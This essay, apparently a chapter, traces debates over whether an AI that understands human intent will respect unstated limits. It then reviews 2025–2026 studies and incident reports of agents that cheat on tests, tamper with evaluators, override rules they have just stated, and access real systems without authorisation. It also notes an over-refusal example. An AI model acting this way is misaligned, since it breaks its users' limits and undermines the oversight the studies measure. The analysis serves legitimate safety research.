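Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) answered Loosemore's earlier argument in 2013. MIRI was the new name of the institute that Kruel had criticised. Bensinger imagines someone who asks a superintelligence to fulfil their values and ends up in a heap of ashes. The victim reasons that the disaster can't have happened, because the machine was smart enough to understand the wish and powerful enough to grant it, and nobody made it hateful. The victim has overlooked the possibility that the machine understands the wish perfectly but is pursuing a different goal.

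Bensinger objects to the natural solution of programming the machine to do what we mean. Programmers write the goal for a "seed", a first version that then improves itself, and the seed may not be able to understand that instruction. The superintelligence that could understand it doesn't exist yet, so it can't help write the code. Telling the seed to adopt good values once it is clever enough has the same problem. The programmers have to give it a test for recognising good values, and its successors will apply that test, flaws included, long after they know what the programmers would have preferred.

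Bensinger also doubted that teaching a machine to understand meaning would be easier than stating human values, since "meaning" might turn out to be ten thousand unrelated problems. A seed AI, the initial version of a self-improving system, only has to be good at programming to start improving itself. Humans can already rewrite software, even though they can't work out what all of humanity would want on reflection.

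Feedback from the world tends to correct a machine's beliefs without correcting its aims. If a machine has false beliefs about steel, it will make bad predictions and the wire it makes will snap, exposing the error. But a machine that gives human welfare no weight can predict the strength of steel, or the behaviour of its programmers, as well as any other machine.

For any machine, knowing what its designers intended is different from aiming to do it. The timing argument, however, depends on when machines come to understand ordinary English. It is strong if that happens only when they are about to become uncontrollable, and much weaker if it happens years earlier.

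### A goal the machine has to work out

In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen takes a different approach, trying to make the machine's aim depend on its understanding. He points out that even "maximise paperclips" is hopelessly vague. It doesn't settle whether staples count, or a clip 20 nanometres long, or one so flimsy that it snaps at a touch. It also leaves open whether something is still a paperclip if it could never hold paper, because all the paper and everyone who might use it have become paperclips. If a clip must have some chance of being useful, the maximiser is much less threatening.

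Nobody can answer every such question in advance, so the machine has to learn its final goal. But learning needs a standard of correctness, and whatever standard the machine uses seems to be its real final goal. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma. He replies that people do revise their final goals for reasons, as Scrooge does when he comes to value company over cash. In his view, the standard they use is coherence, meaning how well their aims, beliefs and plans fit together. He thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself.

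Petersen then argues that coherence leads to ethics:

1. A coherent agent makes plans that its future selves will carry out, so it has to treat their goals as continuous with its own.
2. Software can copy and split itself, so there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant.
3. The same continuity runs backwards, which makes the human designers the machine's predecessors and their intentions evidence about its goal.
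4. The designers' goals have no sharp boundary with other people's either. A machine that makes all these goals cohere is doing something very like ethical reasoning.

The step from descendants to designers is the weakest in Petersen's argument. A machine has an obvious reason to want its successors to share its goals, since they will carry on its work, but no matching reason to adopt the goals of its designers, who have already done their part. Petersen also admits that a thoroughly coherent agent might aim at maximum suffering, which is why he needs the extra steps. Adding "useful" to a goal doesn't make it bounded either, since a machine that maximises useful paperclips might cover the country in paper mills to produce paper for the clips to hold.

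Petersen puts the chance that superintelligence would automatically be ethical at only about 30%. He also makes an exception for goals simple enough to write down in full. If engineers could define a paperclip by its alloy, shape and size, and a superintelligence could have the goal of maximising those, he says we would still be in serious trouble. This reverses Kruel's view of detail, because Petersen thinks a machine consults anyone's intentions only when gaps in its specification force it to.

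### What language models changed

GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, could discuss all of Petersen's questions about paperclips, and nobody thought it was about to take over the world. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that this should change some minds at MIRI. He found a 2010 comment in which Yudkowsky praised the remark that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Bensinger has since acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect such language ability so early.

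Many people had made a cruder version of the point, that MIRI expected AI to misunderstand human values and turned out to be wrong. Barnett rejects it. He separates three things a machine might have:

- an understanding of human values, which it could keep to itself or lie about
- a usable function, which people can query to find out how good or bad an outcome is
- a motive to bring about the outcomes that the function rates highly

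MIRI always expected a superintelligence to understand what its designers intended. Barnett claims that its researchers also thought it would be hard to get a usable function for judging outcomes, and that GPT-4 came close to providing one. When asked whether a plan that floods a town is acceptable, GPT-4 gives a sensible answer that anyone can read. Barnett expected later models that also handle images to judge outcomes about as reliably as an ordinary person, and offered to bet on it. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

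The old texts give him a fair amount of support. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares warned that a machine acts as programmed, and that its formal specification could fit human intentions poorly. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about.

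MIRI's research agenda from the same year, which Barnett quotes, supports both sides. It describes writing out the operators' full intentions as implausible even for simple tasks, which is the difficulty Barnett says has shrunk. It also warns that working out the intended goal isn't enough, since people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't give up contraception. This example also counts against Loosemore, because he classes humans as swarm-relaxation intelligences, yet they see no contradiction in using contraception while knowing what produced their desires.

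Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what humans approve of. He said the difficulty was always getting the right thing into its preferences, and that complexity matters because it makes that thing so large. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual-motion machine, which might be part of the design but were never the obstacle. In his May 2024 note on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, he complained that people were misrepresenting the essay as a claim about what machines couldn't understand.

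The note is right about the Outcome Pump, which can't misunderstand anything. The rest of the essay is less clear. It opens by sorting genies partly by intelligence and argues that no list of conditions captures what you want, so a reader in 2007 could reasonably have concluded that writing the wish was a large part of the problem. But whether a usable judge of outcomes makes a safe machine easier to build today matters more than what MIRI believed in 2007.

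One commenter made the optimistic case that, although human values may take a huge amount of information to describe, a program can now contain a short instruction to ask a language model what is good. A sceptic replied that an instruction to dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers is just as short. A third person thought this comparison unfair, because a stranger on the telephone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while a language model can be part of the system that makes it.

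Another, more worrying reply in that discussion is that as a machine's model of the world improves, every goal becomes easier to specify, including the bad ones. Suppose training favours simple goals, so that each extra bit needed to specify a goal halves its probability. If human values take 50 bits and an unwanted goal that fits the training equally well takes 40, the unwanted goal is $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as likely. If better understanding reduced these figures to 20 and 10, the ratio would be the same. Understanding helps only if it narrows the gap, or if the training includes cases where the unwanted goal leads to visibly different behaviour. A machine that behaves as intended only until it can pursue something else would avoid producing such cases.

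Barnett restated his argument a year later with more emphasis on behaviour. Language models give sensible verdicts when asked, and they also usually carry out instructions as the user meant them, which the old picture of a machine rigidly following a flawed goal didn't predict. One of Yudkowsky's critics asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences without having them. The question is fair, because the claim that a system doesn't care should imply something about what it will do. It does if the system's good behaviour depends on its circumstances, because that behaviour should then fail in unfamiliar situations, or when the system would benefit from misbehaving and nobody is watching.

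### Having the concept and acting on it

Yudkowsky and Soares set out their current view on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* responds to a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained language models to write flawed code. The models also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as declaring themselves Nazis. This result suggests that a model has something like a general direction for good and bad conduct, so training it to behave well in one respect might improve its behaviour in others.

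Yudkowsky and Soares count this as minor good news, and expect it to make relatively weak AIs more useful than they had thought. But they argue that it wouldn't make a superintelligence safe. The concept of goodness that a model picks up is probably a little off, perhaps because it gives too much weight to social consensus, and a superintelligence that pursued it hard would bring about bad results. Their example of a skewed concept is Meta's Llama 2, which refused to explain how to gut a fish on the grounds that it was unethical.

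Their other reason is that a model can have a concept without being driven by it. ChatGPT will say that nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions, yet it has gone on to encourage them. Light training can make the same model profess good values or bad ones. They think nobody knows how to grow an AI that robustly pursues one chosen concept and nothing else, and that developers get a complicated mixture of drives instead.

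The ChatGPT example is good evidence that an AI's conduct can differ from its stated values. It is weaker evidence that such an inconsistent mixture of drives is dangerous, since people are also like this and few of them try to seize the world. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, suggests that AIs with somewhat alien motives might still be reliable enough for real use, even in situations unlike their training. Its writer is still alarmed by the idea of relying on smarter-than-human systems of this kind to turn down chances to take power, and thinks that if early generations have to be like this, developers should move quickly to a different arrangement.

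Many limits also require less than the standard of "one chosen concept and nothing else". A paperclip plant needs a machine that stops at a million clips and reliably doesn't take the neighbour's land, not one that pursues goodness with all its strength. An imperfect concept of theft may be adequate for that, provided the machine isn't searching hard for cases where the concept fails.

### Systems that learned by imitation

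In AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that current systems don't search in that way. The classic argument, they say, treated an AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals, but language models learn by imitating human text, so their apparent goals are roughly human. The classic argument also implies that better reasoners will maximise more. Models have become excellent reasoners, yet it is hard to imagine one getting its user some paperclips and then using up the world's resources to recount them.

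This is good evidence against the claim that any capable AI will behave like a maximiser. Salib and Goldstein also say that it seems to refute the concerns about instrumental convergence, but that goes too far, because a model that fetches some paperclips and stops was never pursuing an open-ended goal.

Salib and Goldstein are also unsure how long this reassurance will last. Developers now train language models in a further stage that rewards long chains of reasoning for reaching correct answers in fields such as mathematics, where a program can check them. Salib and Goldstein compare this to the way AlphaZero learned board games, and think it could pull models away from human-like behaviour. Imitation training rewards a model for acting as a person would, including the restraint that people show without mentioning it. When the reward depends only on correct answers, a model that gets one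 by using someone else's computer without permission earns the same reward as one that doesn't, unless the developers also score how the model got there.

Human-like goals wouldn't remove the danger either, since people have human goals and still fight wars over scarce resources. Salib and Goldstein expect similar competition between humans and AIs. They propose giving sufficiently capable systems the right to make contracts, own property and bring some lawsuits, so that cooperation benefits them more than violence. The limits would then come from the system's surroundings rather than its goal, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield found for most limits on human workers.

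### Writing the intent down

Developers now publish long documents, often called model specs, that describe how their models should behave, instead of relying on models to pick up everyone's intentions from text alone. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) report in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that companies around the world have begun to do this with little independent guidance, and identify eight open problems in writing such documents.

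In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a case. The new edition has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI treats the first as the foundation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. The Model Spec also sets out a chain of command for resolving conflicts between instructions, and a new part explains how a model should use earlier conversations and other context to work out what someone wants.

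Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* contains the passages most relevant to missing limits. The Spec warns against following instructions "only literally", because a model is most needed in cases that its users didn't foresee. It warns equally against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants and acting on that. The model should raise the issue and leave the decision to the person. For instance, if a user is about to send an angry email, it can point out that they may regret it.

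A paperclip order with no quantity shows how this might work. A model that follows the Spec would check last month's order, and ask the customer if it was still unsure. If the customer had instead typed a million where a thousand seems likelier, the model would query it. If the customer confirmed the million, the model would make them, as long as that broke no firm boundary. This is close to what the foreman does, and it doesn't require anyone to have listed the river or the neighbour's land.

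Some clauses address loopholes that writers on paperclip maximisers worried about for years. A model must not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden work or doing it indirectly, which would rule out building a second machine to exceed the first one's quota. It must support oversight, correction and shutdown. It must treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a simulation or test, unless explicitly told otherwise. But OpenAI moved the section on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can override. Mowshowitz regrets this, though it may change little in practice. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

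Anthropic's equivalent for its Claude models is a constitution which, like the Model Spec, is long and relies on judgement where instructions run out. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as principles and rules of action, and the constitution as emphasising character and virtue. He thinks the October edition widened the contrast. A rule against delegating forbidden work is fairly easy to test but covers only that kind of evasion. A character with no inclination to evade instructions would also cover evasions nobody has thought of, but it is much harder to tell whether a model has one.

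### What the document controls

A model spec affects a model only through what developers do with it, such as choosing which behaviour to reward, so the spec is not itself the model's objective. When OpenAI released the October edition of its spec, it told reporters that current models don't yet fully reflect the document and that it is looking for new training methods to help them absorb its principles, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

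Even measuring compliance accurately takes more than the Spec itself. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes tests in which one model grades another's answers against the Spec. In theory, the grader should need only the Spec, but the researchers found that grading became more accurate when they added a short note on what counts as compliance for each prompt. For one prompt, the note says that only a single haiku complies. If a grader can need help applying the Spec to a poem, it will probably need more help to judge whether an agent that used a borrowed password acted within the spirit of its instructions.

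Training a model on a clause such as "do not get around restrictions" could have several results. The model could adopt the clause as an internal limit, form a habit that holds in situations resembling the training and lapses elsewhere, or treat the clause as an obstacle to respect only when somebody is likely to check. We can't learn from the document which of these the training produced.

The document also doesn't restrict what a model can physically do. A spending cap on a company account works even if the model misreads its instructions, as long as the model can't get round the cap. The document does determine what the developer has publicly committed to. It gives trainers and testers a common target and lets outsiders identify a failure that might otherwise pass for a design choice.

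A milder form of Bensinger's timing problem remains. The Spec instructs models to interpret OpenAI's instructions, including those in the Spec itself, in the same spirit as a user's. A model therefore needs sound judgement to interpret the document meant to teach it sound judgement. The problem is milder because a current model can read the document, discuss it and point out its gaps, whereas Bensinger's seed couldn't have read it at all. But the model will fill those gaps as the designers would have wished only if training has already given it some reason to.

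## How current AI agents treat limits nobody stated

Suppose an AI agent, meaning a language model that can act through software tools, has the job of keeping 500 paperclips in an office cupboard. When the supplier runs out, the agent might take 200 from another department because it doesn't realise that anyone would mind. It might take them even though it realises that someone would mind. Or it might find another supplier and keep ordering after the count passes 500.

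An agent that takes paperclips another department needs may have missed that need, or it may have known and taken them anyway. Telling the agent about the need helps only in the first case. Neither failure implies that the agent would go on collecting paperclips once the cupboard was full, and only ordering that never ends is runaway optimisation in the sense of the paperclip thought experiment.

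### Holding a quantity at its target

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) ran something close to a laboratory test of the paperclip story. They gave two small language models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, four simple tasks, with ten runs of 100 steps. One task was to keep a quantity close to a target while random fluctuations pushed it up and down. At each step the model chose how much of a resource to consume, and consuming it raised the quantity. If the quantity was too high, the model only had to wait.

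Both models mostly managed this with one quantity. With two independent quantities, each with a target of 100, they often began well and then consumed far too much of one. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both near their targets for about 40 steps, then let one climb to 232 units above its target. In another, it asked for 15 units at step 31, then 20, 25 and 30. It kept raising its request by five, with a few interruptions, and asked for 325 at step 99. By then one quantity was almost 11,000 above its target and the other was six below.

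The instructions stated both targets, so the model wasn't filling a gap in them when it pursued a bounded goal far past the bound. But the run looks more like continuing a number sequence than planning, because a planner trying to get as much as possible would have no obvious reason to work up to 325 in steps of five. One hypothesis in *BioBlue* is that the models increasingly copied the pattern of their own recent actions instead of following the instructions, though this doesn't explain why it happened only with several objectives.

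Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that the models' failures resembled runaway optimisation too consistently to be mere incoherence. Some of that consistency may come from the task. A model could raise a quantity but never lower it, so careless consumption always ends in an overshoot. A program that picked a random number from 0 to 10 at each step would consume about 500 units in 100 steps and finish hundreds above the target. The long stretches of good control count against pure carelessness, but a simple fault can also appear after a long period of good control.

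The models had mixed results on the other two tasks. In one, they harvested a renewable resource. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much for the resource to regrow properly, while GPT-4o mini often took too little, even when the stock was at its maximum. The other task asked them to grow two totals, with diminishing returns on each. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku split its ten units per step fairly evenly at first, but by step 11 it was giving all ten to one total. It finished with 1,076 and 154, whereas an even split would have brought both to 615. A hint about the need for balance reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

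Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose their examples to illustrate the failures and don't report how many runs went wrong, so we can't tell how often such failures happen. Both models date from 2024 and are much weaker than the agents companies now use. The results make it plausible that a language model can stop keeping to a stated limit during a long task, but the tasks gave the models no way to seize resources or resist being switched off.

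### Limits that agents miss

Ordinary tasks usually leave more limits unstated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case from a test that the AI security company Gray Swan runs to measure how often agents cheat. An agent had to free up space in a shared cache, where software teams keep files they expect to reuse. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

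The instructions for the job didn't mention the other team's needs, much as the paperclip order didn't mention the river. We can't tell from the outcome alone whether the agent missed this limit because it never checked who was using the file, or overrode it by deleting the file after checking.

One way to separate these is to state the limit and see what changes. Kouremetis (2026) did this in *Every Model Cheats*, using 22 models, 23 cybersecurity tasks and three versions of the instructions, 1,518 runs in total. Without a rule against cheating, 37.1% of the successful runs involved it. Under the strictest instructions, the overall rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, so about three-quarters of the cheating depended on what the instructions said.

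Eight models still succeeded at least once by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four models cheated more under some of the stricter wording. The strictest version also warned that cheating would count as automatic failure, so part of the drop in cheating may come from the penalty rather than the information. That would fit the distinction between a rule added alongside a goal and a rule that is part of the goal.

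An agent's surroundings can also give it the wrong idea of what is acceptable. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Reward hacking here means cheating on a task to pass an automatic check. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. The other two-thirds followed the unstated requirement that the work should actually solve the problem.

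Teammates' behaviour changed this substantially. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as not accepted. The agents then worked on a new problem with no record to copy from. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

Current AI agents seem to infer unstated limits from the examples around them, so their grasp of those limits may be only as good as the examples. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

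### Limits that agents notice and override

Agents often break a limit they have just described correctly. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside the intended scope of a test or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. It didn't prompt any model to cheat. The institute used an automatic monitor to check each agent's reasoning and actions, and it treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases.

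According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) likewise notes that agents sometimes ignore instructions they refer to in their own reasoning. A better understanding of the instructions wouldn't have helped much in these cases.

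*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check or altering the code that measures success. In 72% of the cheating episodes, the model wrote out an explicit rationale, and models often presented the shortcut as legitimate problem-solving.

Agents are more likely to override limits when a task is harder. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. The experiments in *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure* tested the extreme case by giving four models a sorting task that they couldn't complete honestly, in 24 scenarios with different threats and prohibitions. The agents often tampered with the evaluation to pass, sometimes after the instructions forbade it, and often admitted that they were being dishonest to avoid failure.

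A simple calculation fits this pattern. Suppose a model acts as if passing a task earns 1 point and breaking a rule loses 0.3, and cheating works 90% of the time. Cheating then earns 0.6 points on average, so the model works honestly on tasks where honest work succeeds more than 60% of the time and cheats on the rest. If it were tested only on easy tasks, it would appear never to break the rule. On a task that can't be done honestly, it follows the rule only if breaking it loses more than 0.9 points.

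Most incidents outside purpose-built benchmarks are also of this kind. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models acted on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. The models used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits in one of their own tools. In most cases, they worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than incidents it had reported earlier in the year.

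It is hard to say how much these models understood. An agent that meets a limit in its own tool could easily mistake a deliberate restriction for a fault and try to get past it, as a person might push harder on a locked door they think is stuck. It has less excuse with a fee, since anyone can tell that the owner wants payment.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a more serious case. UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Internet access was deliberately switched on, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general releases. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

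Incorrect instructions contributed to four other incidents, in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A model may respect the rule against breaking into real companies and still break into one that it mistakes for part of an exercise. OpenAI's instruction to treat side effects as real unless told otherwise wouldn't have covered these tests, because the models had been told otherwise.

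In an assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it didn't believe the model had "dangerous coherent goals", but that it had seen the model willing to take misaligned actions to complete tasks. This resembles the agent that jumps red lights to deliver milk on time. An agent with a bounded task may still find it useful to break into a server, so bounding the task doesn't make the agent's methods safe. But a bounded task gives the agent no further use for the server once it has what it needed.

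There is much less evidence about agents given a goal without stated limits and a chance to gather resources. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes resource proliferation and survival-driven behaviour among the failures it evaluates in escape scenarios. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* says that Claude Opus 4.6 behaved worse when testers pushed it to optimise its goals, for example by sending unauthorised emails. This suggests that stressing one goal makes a model give less weight to everything else, though sending unauthorised emails is far less serious than a takeover.

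### How often agents stay within limits

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 20 models, has the best single set of figures on how much models differ. Each model attempts 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. A model's cheating rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives the rates for some of the models that the tracker's front page leaves out.

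| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

All these models are capable enough to attempt the same jobs, but the worst cheats almost 80 times as often as the best, so a capable agent doesn't have to be one that cheats frequently. The low scores don't prove that the agents would behave as well elsewhere, because a model might recognise a test and behave better during it, and the scenarios can't include every limit that a user might leave out.

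Estimates from everyday use are lower still. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its completions (single responses). But a long task can take many responses, and at 200 per task, a rate just under 0.01% would allow such an episode in up to 2% of tasks.

The size of a search can also be misleading, because the opportunity to cross a limit seems to matter a great deal. After finding its four incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, but most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to do anything similar. Three of the four incidents came from about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access during a cybersecurity test, a rate of one in 47,000. UK AISI's rate of nine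 in 43 is far higher, but it is for a different model with open internet access and uses a broader definition of what counts.

Audits also disagree about how often agents cheat. For one cybersecurity benchmark, Kouremetis reports a figure of 37.1% of successes and contrasts it with a figure of 0.3% of all records from NIST, the US standards agency. The two figures use different denominators, and both depend on how hard the auditors looked. NIST says that people confirmed each cheat it reported, but that its review may have missed others. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of them with elements of both overreach and deception. The list shows that such cases occur but not how often, because it has no denominator.

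Agents in ordinary use work under external limits, which may include caps on spending, output length and time, and restrictions on which tools they can use. Many tasks end before the agent reaches any of these caps, because it reports that it has finished. This is decent evidence against the idea that any capable agent will keep going unless somebody stops it. A run that ends at a cap is not evidence either way, because nobody sees what the agent would have done next.

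External limits of this kind work fairly well when engineers build them properly. In Thaman's benchmark, simple changes to the environment cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The changes did not make the models less successful. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports no case of a model breaking out of the company's sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, in recent evaluations run inside its own sandbox tooling. Models did exploit configuration mistakes, but they compromised nothing outside. Anthropic has also added a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

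### Why training doesn't deliver the stated objective

All this evidence is about behaviour, because nobody can learn what a trained system will pursue just by reading its training objective. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, give the name "Objective Satisfaction Assumption" to the belief that training produces a model that satisfies its objective. They argue that the belief is false for any realistic system. If $L$ measures a model's error over everything it might meet, $\hat f$ is the trained model and $f^*$ the best possible one, then

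$$L(\hat f) - L(f^*) = E_{\text{app}} + E_{\text{est}} + E_{\text{opt}}$$

The approximation error $E_{\text{app}}$ arises because a network of limited size can't represent every function. The estimation error $E_{\text{est}}$ arises because training uses a limited sample of the world, and the optimisation error $E_{\text{opt}}$ because training stops before it finds the best settings. The assumption holds only if these three errors add up to zero, which never happens in practice.

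Estimation error matters most here. A vision model that learned to recognise insects from photographs taken in the wild may fail on an unusual background because it has learned to associate leaves with insects. A model that learned to make paperclips in a simulated factory might likewise make them badly in a real one, or stop at its quota only in the simulation. The possibility of such errors gives us reason to doubt the paperclip story's assumption that a machine ends up maximising what its designers wrote, but also to doubt that it will respect the limits they wrote.

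Maier and colleagues nevertheless conclude that developers need a firm limit on optimisation. They rely on recent mathematical work on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. That work suggests that the outcome of optimising a measure depends on whether extreme scores come mostly from real quality or from errors in the measure.

In a hypothetical pool of a million candidate models, true worth is spread evenly from 0 to 10. The measure scores all of them correctly except 100, which it overrates by 100 points. Picking from the top half by score gives an average worth of about 7.5, and picking from the top 1% gives about 9.9. Picking from the top 100 gives only overrated models, whose average worth is 5 if the errors are random. If the measure tends to overrate harmful models, narrowing the selection from the top 1% to the top 100 turns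 a very good selection into a very bad one.

Maier and colleagues call the harmful case a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI, since human preferences leave many ways for the measure to go wrong. They suggest stopping training early or restricting the size of the model, but they also accept that nobody can find the breaking point in advance. This makes their remedy hard to apply, because developers can't tell whether a given limit is low enough to stay below that point. A lower limit can reduce the risk, but nobody can say by how much.

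The further conclusion that people would lose control of AI needs another assumption. The optimisation in their mathematics is the search for good network settings during training, which differs from a trained agent's search for good plans. They argue that training will favour agents that keep themselves running and gather resources, because such agents score better on many tasks. That is plausible if the training tasks reward such behaviour, but an agent gets no practice in enlarging its budget if every training task keeps that budget fixed.

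### Coherent and erratic failures

If trained models don't reliably maximise anything, they might fail by being erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by splitting a model's errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

A model's error comes from bias when it gives the same wrong answer every time, and from variance when its answers scatter. Its *error-incoherence* is the share of error that comes from variance. A paperclip maximiser would score close to zero because it does the wrong thing consistently.

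Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more erratic their failures became. Even among repeated attempts at the same question, the longer half had more erratic errors but roughly the same accuracy.

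Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, and the results there were noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate an optimiser step by step. Making the networks larger reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more often than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

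Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so an increase is easy to misread as more erratic behaviour. Suppose a small model has 40 units of squared bias and 60 of variance, and a larger one has 5 and 15. Incoherence rises from 60% to 75%, even though the larger model is less erratic in absolute terms and has much less systematic error.

The BioBlue overshoots all went in one direction, but which quantity ran away, and when, varied from run to run. Gray Swan's averages are also ambiguous. A model with a 50% cheating rate might be erratic, cheating half the time in every scenario, or very consistent, always cheating in half the scenarios and never in the others.

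Hägele and colleagues make an exception for badly specified goals. Their tasks had correct answers, so the training objective and the designers' wishes presumably agreed. When the two differ, part of the bias comes from the objective, and a more capable model won't remove it. Suppose this part is 3, the rest of the bias is 1, and the variance is 64. The total error is $(3+1)^2 + 64 = 80$, of which 80% is variance. If a more capable model cuts the rest of the bias to zero and the variance to 1, the total error falls to $3^2 + 1 = 10$, of which only 10% is variance. The error is then much smaller, and nearly all of it is consistent.

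A limit that nobody stated and training never enforced belongs in that remaining part. So the study is reassuring about agents that misunderstand a good objective, but much less so about agents that accurately understand a bad one.

### More capable agents

More capable models should have somewhat less reason to cheat, because they can solve more tasks honestly. But people will also set them harder tasks, and Thaman's results suggest that limits hold less well where honest work starts to fail. UK AISI warns, as The Decoder reports, that the consequences could grow even if the rate of cheating stays the same, since a more capable model may find methods that do more harm and are harder to detect. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports a similar worry about moving from minor tasks to important ones. An Anthropic study described by InternetUA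 gives this worry some support, since models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

Short tests can miss failures that appear only in longer tasks. GPT-4o mini began its overshoot at step 42 in one run, so a 30-step test would have missed it. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing to keep to a limit at each step has about a 10% chance of failing within 100 steps, and will almost certainly fail within 10,000. A hard spending cap limits the damage whether the agent is planning or stuck repeating a pattern.

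An agent becomes worrying when it is willing to override limits and its goal never ends. Current agents have shown this willingness, mostly in tasks that end when they find a file or pass a test. Telling the same agent to keep raising a company's profits removes that stopping point and gives it a reason to keep acquiring servers.
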